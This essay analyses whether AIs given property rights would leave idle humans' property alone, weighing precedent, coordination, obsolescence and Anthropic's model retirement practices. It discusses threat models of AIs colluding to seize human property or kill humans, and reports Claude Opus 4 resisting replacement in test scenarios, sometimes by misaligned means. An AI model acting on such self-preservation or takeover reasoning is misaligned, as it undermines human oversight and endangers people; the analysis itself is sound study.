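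Some writers are much more pessimistic about training. *The problem* (2025), a LessWrong post first published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, argues that most of the goals a superintelligent AI could have would be very bad for humans, and that being unable to predict an AI's goals is no reason for optimism. This is a good argument against assuming that AIs will care about us by default. But training on human writing doesn't pick goals at random, and Wang and colleagues' agents had evidently learned some consideration for humans somewhere. No experiment has shown whether such consideration would survive in AIs far more capable than their makers.

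### Norms without instincts

Assadi can answer the critics without assuming that AIs would care about anyone. He points out that hunter-gatherers had nothing like modern property rights, and cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who called their economic system "socially enforced altruism". If humans learned to respect strangers' property without an instinct for it, the critics can't simply assume that AIs would need human instincts to do the same.

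This is a fair reply to the claim that only human nature makes property safe. But other instincts helped people learn to respect property. The bands Boehm described punished stingy hunters with ridicule and exclusion, which work because people hate being laughed at or left out. Modern societies use the same feelings against thieves. An AI might have no such feelings, although it could still lose business if it stole and other AIs then refused to deal with it.

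The hunter-gatherers' rules would also suit some idle humans better than modern rules do. A band that made its best hunter share his meat fed people who had caught nothing. A human without assets among AIs would be in much the same position, and would gain nothing from AIs' respect for property unless some owner chose to share or had to. If sharing comes more naturally to humans than respecting property does, then Assadi's evidence is mildly bad news for people who own nothing, because AIs without human instincts might be less likely to develop the sharing norm those people would need.

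### Safe for a different reason

Hanson would not want humans to rely on AIs' affection. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that modern ways of preventing war and theft depend little on empathy or similarity between distant people, and far more on the ability to make commitments and monitor important actions. He allows that robots' values make some difference, but thinks worrying about those values distracts people from better ways to live in peace with powerful strangers.

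If developers succeeded in training AIs to care about humans, idle humans would be safe mainly because of the AIs' values. Suppose the AIs found a way to take everything humans owned without making any AI's property less secure. AIs that had spared humans only to protect their own institutions would then have no reason to hold back, but AIs that cared about humans would still leave them alone and would probably also feed humans who owned nothing. The comparison with retirees would then add very little, because such AIs would treat humans well whether or not workers had ever spared retirees.

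Trained care and the law could still back each other up. If one company's training failed, its AIs might want to rob humans but fear the law that other AIs enforced. Suppose, for illustration, that trained care has a 20 percent chance of failing and the law has a 50 percent chance. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 10 percent. They probably wouldn't be independent, because AIs that had stopped caring about humans might also run the courts. The chance of losing both could then be as high as 20 percent.

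AIs might also fall somewhere between caring deeply about humans and obeying the law only when it benefits them. A contributor to *on owning galaxies*, another LessWrong discussion, thinks there is a strong possibility that AIs will follow their developers' written specifications in the spirit intended, rather than pursue the good of humanity and redistribute all wealth. The contributor thinks AIs already follow their specifications this way. Such AIs could respect property and carry out the decisions of elected governments because their specifications required it. Owners would then be fairly safe, but people without assets would depend on whether human voters were willing to tax the owners, much as many retirees depend on voters today.

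## Would AIs respect human property to keep their own safe?

AIs that didn't care about humans might still leave human property alone if stealing it would make the AIs' own property less safe, as Hanson and Assadi both argue.

### Siding with the victim

If a thousand AIs of roughly equal power had no law, the strongest group could rob the others until a stronger group formed and robbed it in turn. The AIs would waste a lot on weapons and guards. Nearly all would gain from a lasting peace, but the group on top at any moment would rather keep stealing.

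Law can stop attacks if almost everyone commits in advance to side with the victim. Fifty AIs could easily overpower one human, but they would then face the other 950. The victim's own strength hardly matters. A frail widow doesn't need to fight off burglars if the police can, and humans could be safe in the same way among vastly more powerful AIs. But this only works if no single AI or small group of AIs is stronger than all the others combined.

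Rules about property suit this kind of commitment because breaches are easy to see. An AI could much more easily check whether its neighbour had taken someone's house than whether the neighbour meant well. People already deal with large companies this way. An inspector can find out whether a factory gives its workers toilet breaks, but would struggle to tell whether its owners had good values.

The commitment would fail if most of the AIs, weighted by power, decided to rob humans together. Organising this would be risky, because the plotters would have to recruit the AIs that were supposed to punish them. An AI that heard about the plot would have good reason to report it, since the others might punish it for keeping quiet. If the plotters needed 500 recruits and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting them, the chance that nobody did would be less than 1 percent.

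AIs plotting to rob humans would also have reason to fear that they might be robbed next. Once a majority has robbed one minority, everyone will find it easier to believe that a majority could rob another, and will be more willing to join in. The strongest AIs may feel sure that they will always be in the majority, but they may be unable to form one without AIs that are less sure.

Retirees are poor evidence that people respect others' property to keep their own safe, because empathy explains retirees' safety equally well. Even if people could take everything from the old at no risk, most would probably refuse, out of pity or to look decent.

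A better test is how societies treat people whom most of the public wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Governments have often taken such people's property, sometimes under the guise of justice, but they usually seem to take less than a mob would without law. A convicted burglar typically keeps his own house, and courts carry out the wills of the dead, who can't object. Even these examples are imperfect tests, because the living expect to die and want their own wills respected. Sociopaths mostly obey property law too, but they live among people who would punish them if they didn't. Nobody has seen how well the law would hold up in a society made up entirely of sociopaths.

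### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi asks why the rest of America doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a civil war. Each American outside Alaska would get about $3,000. He accepts that Americans care about Alaskans to some extent, but thinks they hold back mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property and wreck the economy.

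The figures partly support Assadi. Americans own well over $100 trillion, so if seizing Alaska reduced the value of everyone else's property by even 1 percent, they would lose more than they gained. But Alaska is a thought experiment, and he told AXRP that he doesn't offer it as evidence. Alaskans have guns, senators and relatives in other states, so, as with retirees, it is hard to tell what protects them. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, added that an American is in much the same position as an Alaskan. That would not be true of an AI that did all the useful work and an idle human.

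Assadi's real-world example is Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' produce and eliminated private trade between 1918 and 1921, a policy called War Communism. According to the figures he gave AXRP, industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their population. Expropriation can't be the whole explanation, because Russia had just fought the First World War and was in a civil war. The economy recovered after Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921, but the civil war was ending at about the same time.

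War Communism also took property from people who were using it to produce things. A peasant who expected soldiers to take his surplus grain had good reason to plant less. Idle humans could not respond by producing less, because they would already be producing nothing. Filan made a similar objection, that property rights are useful because they get productive people to work and invest, so an economy might lose little by denying those rights to people who produce nothing.

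Japan's land reform after the Second World War is closer to what idle humans would have to fear. The government made landlords sell it most of their tenanted land at fixed prices, then sold the land to the tenants. Inflation soon made the landlords' payments almost worthless. Many of the landlords had lived on rent without farming. Farming didn't collapse without them, and over the next two decades Japan's economy grew faster than almost any other. The new owners already worked the land, just as AIs would already be running the firms if they took over humans' shares.

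Assadi thinks robbing pure rentiers would still hurt the robbers, and it could if AIs lent and invested less after seeing owners lose everything. Japan's experience suggests that investors can regain confidence after such a shock, at least when they understand why the government took property from those particular owners.

### How much fear would be enough

If AIs seized human property, the precedent would make everyone's property less secure, including their own. The resulting loss may not have to be large to deter them. Suppose AIs own 95 of the world's 100 units of property and humans own the other 5. AIs would gain 5 units by taking everything from humans, so they would profit only if their original 95 units lost less than 5 units of value, or about 5.3 percent. If humans owned only 0.1 units, AIs would profit only if their holdings lost less than about 0.1 percent.

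In a fast-growing economy, a short interruption could cost that much. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson expects of the em economy, and a seizure held up all growth for a while, the break-even points would be roughly as follows:

| Human share of property | Loss of AI holdings that cancels the gain | Pause in growth that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 10 days |
| 5% | 5.3% | 2 days |
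| 1% | 1% | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 hour |

The smaller the human share of the economy, the less AIs would gain by seizing it, and the less risk to their own property it would take to deter them. If humans owned 5 percent, an AI would prefer to leave them alone if it thought the precedent of seizing their property would create more than about a 5 percent chance of losing everything it owned in a later seizure. If they owned 0.1 percent, a chance of about one in a thousand would be enough. Humans might be safer in this respect if they let their share of a growing economy shrink.

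However, AIs might see less of a precedent in a small seizure. City governments often clear homeless camps and throw away people's tents and belongings, and homeowners rarely take this as a threat to their houses. If humans' holdings looked as trivial to AIs as a tent does to a homeowner, AIs might not think that seizing them carried even a one-in-a-thousand risk to their own property.

AIs could also gain more from a seizure than the market value of what humans own. Filan told AXRP that early AIs would probably want to kill humans mainly because humans might build rival AIs or get in the way of their plans. Getting rid of humans could then be worth far more to those AIs than human land and shares. The AIs might also share the proceeds unequally. If AIs with 60 of the 95 units kept all 5 seized units, they would gain unless their own holdings lost more than 8.3 percent.

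The strongest AIs might still choose not to rob humans because they needed weaker AIs. Filan imagined a group of AIs that did 60 percent of all work and did not fear being robbed, while weaker AIs did the other 40 percent. Assadi replied that robbing humans could provoke something like a general strike, with the weaker AIs refusing to work for the same wages as before. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers. Assadi thought that the weaker AIs might destroy their own data centres first, and that small, cheap models might always be best for simple jobs, so the winners would have to build new small models. This is plausible, but human safety would then depend on the bargaining power of AIs that don't exist yet.

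### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have property, along with rights to make contracts and sue for harm. But they expect peace to come mainly from trade between humans and AIs, whereas Assadi expects it to come from AIs' fear of one another.

In one model, humans and AIs are two players who each choose whether to attack the other. If both attack, each gets a payoff of 1,000. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where sensible choices by each side leave both worse off.

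The two sides can't escape by signing a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking. It would still make sense for one side to attack if it expected the other to, so both need a reason to expect peace. Salib and Goldstein think the law can supply one by acting as a focal point, which gives everyone the same expectation.

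The model works only if trade has a long future. If humans ran out of useful things to sell after 1,000 exchanges, AIs would have earned 3,000 from trade and done better to attack. A last round that everyone can foresee is also a problem, as in Samuelson's model of pensions. Humans could sell land and other resources only until AIs had bought what they wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept that after this, AI rights would no longer protect humans unless human labour was still worth something.

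They think human labour could keep its value for a long time, depending on what AIs are short of. If AIs are short of computer chips, they may prefer to hire humans for some tasks, because people don't need chips to live. If AIs are short of energy, every human uses up energy they want, and they would do best to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". The retiree comparison assumes that labour has already lost its value, so by their own account this argument hardly applies to idle humans, though Assadi's still could.

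Another part of Salib and Goldstein's case doesn't depend on labour. In one of their examples, war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent on average, so both should prefer a settlement that gives each side more than that. If AIs were instead 99 percent sure of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent, they could expect about 98 percent, so AIs that already owned 99.9 percent would lose by fighting, while AIs that owned 95 percent would gain. The expected losses from war could therefore protect a very small human share even if nobody feared setting a precedent, unless AIs could expect to lose almost nothing by fighting.

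### "Humans only"

AIs would fear being robbed after humans only if they were unsure where the robbery would stop. If they all thought it would obviously stop with humans, they might have nothing to fear.

A clear dividing line would make a seizure easier to organise as well as less frightening. An AI is less likely to report a plot if it expects the rest of its own side to join. If every AI expects this, the plotters may not even need to recruit anyone. Afterwards, AIs could treat the robbery of humans as a special case, because no other line between owners would be as obvious. (A line between those who work and those who don't might be just as clear, but AIs would have to be confident of staying on the right side of it.)

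People have drawn such lines before. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. Many lost their farms, shops and boats or had to sell them for very little. Other Americans don't seem to have concluded that their own farms were at risk. America had a strong tradition of private property, but the line was clear enough to limit the precedent these losses set for everyone else.

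Seizing one group's property can also harm people outside that group. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, because if the Inquisition arrested a man who owed them money, they never got it back. Portugal's trade suffered, but the Inquisition kept the confiscated wealth and carried on. The harm from setting such a precedent is a poor deterrent if those who seize the property can leave others to bear it.

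The Portuguese case suggests how humans could make themselves harder to rob. If AIs lent humans money, owned firms jointly with them and insured their houses, seizing human property would immediately hurt some AIs. It would also help if the line between humans and AIs were blurry, with many kinds of AI, people who were partly machine, and plenty of trade and friendship across it. The worst arrangement would probably be two separate legal systems, because everyone would know exactly where one group's rights ended. Mixed ownership seems more reliable than a blurry line, since a capable AI could presumably find out who was human.

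Having one legal system for humans and AIs may conflict with other safety measures. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private would make humans less safe. They may well be right, but laws that denied AIs these rights would have to define what an AI is, and would remind everyone of the difference between AIs and humans each time a court applied them. Letting only humans vote would have the same drawback.

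Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against humans just because the two are naturally distinct groups. Most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and most wars don't end in extermination. He attributes the exterminations that do happen to irrational ideology or to threats that one side felt it had to carry out to stay credible. He also questions whether the sides would be AIs against humans, since they could be mixed alliances or, later, rival groups of AIs. He thinks AIs would be most likely to unite if humans kept them as slaves. He points to Haiti, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in 1804, after a successful slave revolt. Giving AIs property would remove that grievance.

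This is a good argument against a race war with AIs, but they could take human property without one. They would only need to agree that humans' property titles no longer counted, even if they didn't hate humans or want them dead. Ending slavery would take away one reason for AIs to unite, but humans and AIs would be just as easy to tell apart.

### One AI, or many that act as one

Assadi names two rules that AIs might prefer to the present system: property for a single dominant AI, and property only for those who coordinate far better than humans can.

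A single AI that could do everything for itself would need no rules to get along with others. Such an AI could emerge if AI research sped itself up so much that one system left the rest of the world behind. Assadi discusses a model of this by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, which depends on r, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and dies out if r is below 1. Based on recent evidence, he thinks r is perhaps 50 percent likely to be above 1, though he calls the estimates "extremely noisy". But he puts the chance of such a runaway acceleration at only 5 to 10 percent, because AIs would have to use existing chips and generate all their own data while it lasted.

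If there is no explosion, he expects AIs to gain power gradually, because they are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. They would spend years working with humans under human property law, and by the time human labour was worthless they would be stuck with it. His examples of what AIs couldn't yet do, such as booking flights, are likely to date quickly, but the argument depends more on how long this mixed period lasts than on which tasks AIs do badly.

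Many separate AIs could be just as dangerous if they could act together perfectly. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly, because even fully rational negotiators may hide their real strength and can't always bind themselves to keep a promise. AIs could show each other their code, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI designed to enforce their agreement, but one side might secretly put a back door in it.

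These problems mostly disappear among copies of the same model. Salib and Goldstein note that if millions of copies share the same goals and can coordinate, they are best treated as one decision-maker. If the 500 recruits were copies that all made the same decision, the chance that nobody would report the plot would be 99 percent instead of less than 1 percent. Law among AIs therefore depends more on how many different models there are than on how many copies are running. If five models did most of the world's work, three of them might make a majority.

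Even if AIs were only somewhat better at coordinating, they could still be far enough ahead of humans to leave them out. Assadi compares this gap to the one between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach. The man may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. Humans don't trade with ants because nobody can explain a trade to an ant. But humans understand buying, selling and owning, he argues, so AIs could keep including them at that level.

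Amazon has to obey police and courts that it doesn't control, so the comparison works only if some larger group of AIs would punish an AI that robbed a human. Filan also noted that humans kill pigs, which seem to understand not wanting to die, even though this might set a bad example for future AIs. Assadi answered that animals don't respect such a rule either and that most people have never thought about the example they set for AIs. He also told AXRP that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian.

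### Conquests and Tasmania

Assadi thinks people exaggerate how often powerful societies took everything from much weaker ones. He says some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. According to the story he told AXRP, the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead.

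These conquerors spared people who were useful to them. Local princes made India easier to govern, and Chinese farmers paid taxes. Idle humans would have no work for AIs to tax, so the adviser's argument wouldn't help them.

The Cherokees' experience is more relevant because they had adopted much of the American system, including modern farming and a similar form of government. President Jefferson's policy was to get Native American tribes to farm this way so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could be pressed into selling the rest. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee territory, but settlers kept moving in, and President Jackson's government forced the Cherokees out. Assadi argues that the removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and fought longer wars.

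That deterrent came from other possible victims who could still fight. The settlers' titles to their own farms remained as secure as before. If AIs robbed all humans at once, no other humans would be left to alarm. Assadi also thinks Jefferson's policy was economically rational, though not necessarily just, and it too would have taken most of the land. The fear of precedent may prevent total seizure much better than it prevents forced sales on bad terms. A human left with a tenth of their wealth might still live very well if they started with a large fortune, but not if they relied on a small pension.

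Assadi's hardest case is Tasmania, which he considers the most plausible example of a total expropriation that was clearly rational for the takers. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and he says its small population gradually lost many technologies, possibly including the ability to make fire, though others dispute this. Europeans arrived around 1800, fought a colonial war against the Tasmanians and removed most of the survivors to a smaller island, where their numbers continued to fall.

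Assadi thinks humans could fare better than the Tasmanians for two reasons. In Tasmania, the gap between the two societies was enormous from the start, and they had never shared a system of property. Filan pointed out that the gap between humans and AIs may well become as large, but Assadi expects the two to have shared a system for a long time by then. Because Tasmania had both disadvantages, the case can't show whether a shared system would have made up for such a gap. The Cherokees shared much more with their neighbours, and the gap was far smaller, but they still lost their land.

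Assadi also makes the doubtful claim that the settlers couldn't negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. In the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled around the island, talked to Aboriginal leaders and persuaded many of the remaining people to leave for Flinders Island. He seems to have promised some of them that they could come back. The ancestors of today's Tasmanian Aboriginal people had no court or ally that could make the colony keep such promises. Humans could talk to AIs and sign contracts with them far more easily, but they would still need somebody stronger to enforce those contracts.

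### When the argument would hold

Fear of setting a precedent would protect humans best if many different kinds of AI owned property, none of them could defeat the rest, and humans and AIs jointly owned a lot of property under the same law. It would fail if one AI, or one family of copies, could defeat the rest alone, and probably also if AIs agreed that they could dispossess only humans without putting their own property at risk. It wouldn't prevent AIs from dispossessing humans through ordinary taxes, and it would only indirectly protect people who own nothing.

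These conditions would also have to last. Filan suggested on AXRP that each AI might have, say, a 0.5 percent chance of starting to take human property, and that once one did, others would have less reason to hold back. If the AIs act independently, the chance that at least one starts is about 39 percent with 100 AIs and over 99 percent with 1,000. Assadi answered that AIs might police one another, as the US government should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land. A few thieves would then do little harm, just as burglars don't bring down property law today. Assadi puts the chance of human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He thinks most of the remaining danger comes from a single AI, or a very well-coordinated group, that pulls ahead so fast that it doesn't need anyone else.

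## Would AIs expect to become obsolete themselves?

A worker who supports pensions can expect to collect one herself. AIs would have a similar reason to leave idle humans alone if they expected to become idle too, while still owning things that newer AIs might want. Even an AI that felt safe today might then worry about how others would treat it once nobody needed its work.

### Ems that grow old

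Hanson expects that after a career that feels like one or two centuries to the em, its mind will be too inflexible to compete well with younger minds. The em could then retire and run at a slower speed, which costs less. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human, so a two-century career would last about ten weeks by the calendar, and working ems would constantly see older ones retire.

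Most ems would earn barely enough to pay for the computers they run on, which makes it hard to save. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, a 2016 Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, describes two ways around this. Suppose running an em at human speed costs $100 a year, and an em has saved $10. At 1 percent interest, its savings earn 10 cents a year, enough to run it at a thousandth of human speed indefinitely. It would experience about one week every twenty years. Alternatively, a thousand copies of the em could pool their savings and pick one at random to retire, while the rest disappeared. The winner would have $10,000 and could live at human speed on the interest.

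A retiree that runs very slowly is exposed to trouble in the faster world around it. At a thousandth of human speed, a day seems to the retiree to last about a minute and a half, and Scott Alexander suggests on Slate Star Codex that a war would probably end such a retirement after a couple of minutes of leisure. Humans would have a milder version of this problem, since fast ems could fit a few millennia of history into a few years. Hanson therefore expects slow em retirees to be humans' allies in keeping em civilisation stable. Alexander compares these retirees to the American retirees' lobby, and thinks they might gain political power out of proportion to their numbers and use it to protect slow, rich people in general.

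Slow retirees might make a weak lobby. American retirees have plenty of time for politics, but while an em at a thousandth of human speed spent a subjective hour writing to a politician, a typical working em would live through more than a century. Hanson also thinks em democracies would probably weight votes by speed, which would give the working em a million times as much say as the retiree. Retired ems would have to pay faster ems to look after their interests, as humans with money could also do.

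Hanson expects that most ems would never retire, because they would be copies made for a short task and would end when the task is done. Such a copy would have no old age of its own to protect. But he also expects ems to feel strongly attached to other copies of the same person, so it might care about the one that does retire, much as a worker cares about her parents. He thinks ordinary robots might eventually outdo ems at nearly every job, which would displace even the most successful ems as humans had been displaced before. He is less sure of this than of robots displacing humans, because ems have more ways to improve than humans do.

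### The A, B and C AIs

Ordinary AIs don't obviously wear out over a career. In his AXRP interview with Assadi, Filan suggested that AIs could take property only from agents that produce nothing. An AI that did even a little useful work would then be safe, so it would have no reason to worry when humans lost their property.

Assadi imagined three kinds of AI that all do some of the work. The A AIs are the weakest, the B AIs are better, and the C AIs are the best. Assadi thinks the A AIs will probably stop being useful one day, but they will still own their savings. They will then be in the same position as humans. If they have helped to establish a norm that others may rob the useless, they can expect to be robbed too. Assadi compared this norm to the War Communism slogan "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" and said it is bad for anyone who plans to retire.

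The same reasoning applies to the B AIs, and to the C AIs if they expect something better to replace them. However, the AIs with the most reason to object to a seizure would have the least power to stop it. The A AIs would be the next to become obsolete after humans, but they would also be doing the least valuable work. The C AIs might be strong enough to stop a seizure, but they would be further from becoming obsolete themselves.

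AIs could also draw the line around humans alone, which would leave an A AI on the safe side even if it later became useless. Human workers could similarly rob only people born before 1960, a group nobody younger can join, but they would probably worry that the next generation would pick a later year. An A AI might likewise suspect that newer AIs, after seeing one set of idle owners lose everything, would target all AIs built before a certain date. But humans and AIs differ much more than people born in 1959 and 1960 do, so the A AI might feel fairly confident that the line would hold. Assadi's example is therefore a better answer to Filan's line between the productive and the unproductive than to a line around humans.

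Assadi also suggested more speculatively on AXRP that AIs might want to retire even if they could still work. Filan doubted that anyone would deliberately build a worker with this wish. He thought people retire mainly because age makes them worse at their jobs, and that they came to look forward to retirement only once it existed. Assadi replied that the prospect of retirement can make people work harder, like startup founders who work hard for ten years so they can sail round the world on a yacht. He said he had no idea whether AIs would feel this way and didn't want the argument to depend on it.

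### AIs that never fall behind

An AI would have much less to fear if its owners or developers could keep upgrading it forever. Assadi raised this possibility and asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade. Developers can keep records of how they trained an AI, look at all of its neurons, and could design it from the start to be easy to modify, whereas evolution did not design the human brain for updates. Assadi pointed out that a digital emulation of a human should have similar advantages. Filan conceded that AI developers so far have mostly made their systems bigger and more confusing.

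Later in the interview, Assadi argued that human upgrades wouldn't have to be as cheap as AI upgrades, because humans would have so much capital at stake that even expensive upgrades might be worth buying. But a human whose upgrades let her compete with AIs would no longer be idle, so this is a somewhat different scenario from retirement. People who couldn't afford the upgrades, or who didn't want anyone modifying their brains, would still depend on the AIs' tolerance.

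Progress could also stop. Filan told AXRP that AIs might eventually get all the improvement they could out of each atom, though he thought this was a long way off and found it plausible that new AIs would keep making old ones obsolete for some time after humans were. Assadi answered that much of the past century's growth came from things like better ways to manage large companies, which have no obvious physical limit. He added that fashions would change even if nothing improved. When he was 12, Silly Bandz, rubber wristbands in the shape of animals, were a craze, and the AIs best at making those might not be the best at making whatever came next.

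If progress ended, the last AIs would have no successors to fear and could safely rob every idle AI. AIs that foresaw this, even long before it happened, would expect to lose their savings however well they treated humans, so they would have less reason not to rob humans. Samuelson's pension model has the same weakness if people can foresee a last generation. Changing fashions would help, because they would make it difficult for any AI to be sure that it was the last.

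Some AIs might still be sure that they wouldn't become obsolete, such as the dominant group that Filan imagined. If the threat of a general strike were the only thing holding that group back, human safety would depend on the weaker AIs' fear of becoming obsolete.

The group could break the strike by running copies of itself in the strikers' place, which human conquerors have never been able to do. Filan and Assadi gave the example that if the other 49 states took Alaska, they wouldn't get copies of Filan or Assadi to work there. Assadi defended the weaker AIs' threat to wreck their own data centres by noting that computers are much easier to break than land. Filan expected people or AIs to guard very valuable computers better, and said it would be harder for a model like Claude to destroy itself than for a human to do so. Assadi countered that people probably spend less on securing each computer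 now that computers are cheaper, and said he had dropped his own many times. They agreed that this was an open question, so it gives humans little assurance of safety.

Assadi's other reply is that simple jobs might always suit small models. This fits his A, B and C example, in which small models fear becoming useless, only if newer small models keep taking over those jobs. A small model could then be valuable enough today for its strike to hurt, and still expect a newer one to replace it next year.

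### What the argument requires of an AI

The condition under which a selfish worker supports pensions, d × p × B > b, also applies to an AI deciding whether to help seize human property. In this case, b is what the AI would gain from the seizure, B is the property it expects to own once it is idle, d is how much it values a dollar then compared with a dollar now, and p is the chance that it would eventually lose its savings because it joined in. For it to lose them this way, the AI has to become idle while it still owns something, and newer AIs have to rob it because of the precedent.

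Suppose an AI owns property worth 95, would gain 5 from the seizure, and has a d of 0.8. Holding back is worthwhile if p is above 5/76, or about 0.07. Suppose also that an idle AI faces a 20 percent chance that newer AIs will follow the precedent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on the kind of AI:

| Kind of AI | Chance of becoming idle | p | d | Value of holding back |
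|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects replacement and keeps its property | 90% | 0.18 | 0.8 | 13.7 |
| Upgraded indefinitely | 2% | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Doesn't care what happens after its replacement | 90% | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first AI has enough reason to give up a gain of 5. The second would need about a one-in-three chance of falling behind before the prospect of its own idleness deterred it. If humans owned very little, so that the gain was 0.1 and the property 99.9, a 0.4 percent chance of falling behind would be enough, provided the AI still saw a 20 percent chance that newer AIs would follow such a small precedent.

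The third AI is as likely as the first to lose its savings, but this doesn't bother it. A human who expects to retire can't easily be so indifferent, because she will still need to eat. For an AI to care about losing its savings, it needs a goal that lasts beyond its working life. The goal might be leisure, as it is for ems, or something in the world that the AI would want to keep funding, such as a forest or a long research project.

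Even then, the AI may not need to be an idle owner. If it trusted a newer model to pursue the same goal, it could give that model its property and stop running. A working AI would then always own the property, so the old AI would gain nothing by protecting idle owners. It would want idle owners to be safe mainly if it expected its successors to have different goals. Assadi thinks this is likely in the long run. He told AXRP that later AIs' values will drift from those of the first ones as people and AIs choose which models to make and copy.

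An AI that owns nothing also has no reason to worry about its retirement, because its B is zero. Assadi wants AIs to have property rights, but he expects the first AIs with these rights to be fairly easy to align. Their creators could train them to hand back most or all of their wages, which would give companies a reason to build them. Such AIs would save very little, so they would have almost nothing to lose from a bad precedent. Their training would have to keep humans safe until later AIs had built up savings. As a compromise, Assadi suggests giving the company a share of less than 100 percent in the AI. Filan found a tax of perhaps 10 percent more convincing, which would let an AI save a good deal.

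### How Anthropic retires its models

Companies already retire AIs quickly. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4 dates from May 2025 and was retired in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year, and Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, lasted about 25 months. Customers get at least 60 days' notice, and their requests to a model fail once it is retired.

If future AIs had careers this short, they would almost certainly notice that replacement was coming. In other respects, today's models are very different from Assadi's A AIs. They own nothing, and he told AXRP that it wouldn't make sense to give property to models like Claude Opus 4.5, because they lack the persistent goals that his proposal requires. They also usually stop running when they are retired, whereas a retired teacher goes on living and spending.

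It isn't clear what becomes obsolete. An AI that identified with its weights, the numbers learned in training that distinguish one model from another, would see each new release as a rival. An AI that identified with the character called Claude might see the same release as its own upgrade, and conclude that it would never retire as long as Anthropic kept making Claudes. Its p would be close to zero, even though Anthropic replaced the software just as often.

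In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences the model has about future models, but the company doesn't promise to act on them. Its reasons for the policy include the possibility that models have morally relevant experiences and the risk that a model might misbehave to avoid replacement.

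Claude Opus 3, which retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that, besides being stored, the model is still available to paying users, and that Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays after it asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Staff review and post the essays but don't edit them. Opus 3 has no savings, so revenue from newer models presumably funds it, as in a pay-as-you-go pension. Anthropic hasn't committed to doing the same for every model, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it keeps available.

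Anthropic is also exploring whether to give past models "some concrete means of pursuing their interests". This would come closest to the position of a human retiree, especially if the means included money. For now, a retired model depends entirely on a promise that it cannot enforce and that lasts only as long as the company does.

### What models have said about replacement

According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement in a pilot interview. It asked the company to standardise the interviews and to help users who had become attached to particular models. Opus 3 told its interviewers that it was "at peace" with its own retirement, but hoped that its "spark" would survive in some form to guide future models.

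Other models have objected to being replaced. In fictional test scenarios where it faced replacement, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if the new model didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it sometimes turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". An AI that cares about its successor's values cares about something beyond its own working life. This suggests that some models might respond to the prospect of obsolescence roughly as Assadi's argument requires, though Opus 4 had no savings at stake and the scenarios were invented.

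Anima Labs, a research group that studies models' inner lives, has published 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about their own retirement. It reports that all current Claude models preferred to continue and were averse to ending, whoever the interviewer was. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay written on the group's behalf, adds that newer models mind much less than older ones. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted psychologically to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

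These statements are weak evidence about what models want. Anthropic was asking about its own decision, Anima Labs strongly objects to the way companies retire models, and each got answers that suited it fairly well. Anthropic accepts that context and a model's trust in the company can bias the model's answers. Models have also been trained on a great deal of human writing about death, so they could write movingly about it without dreading anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 as settled and content with its circumstances, but also as unusually sceptical of its own reports. The model repeatedly asked the company to check them against evidence of its internal states.

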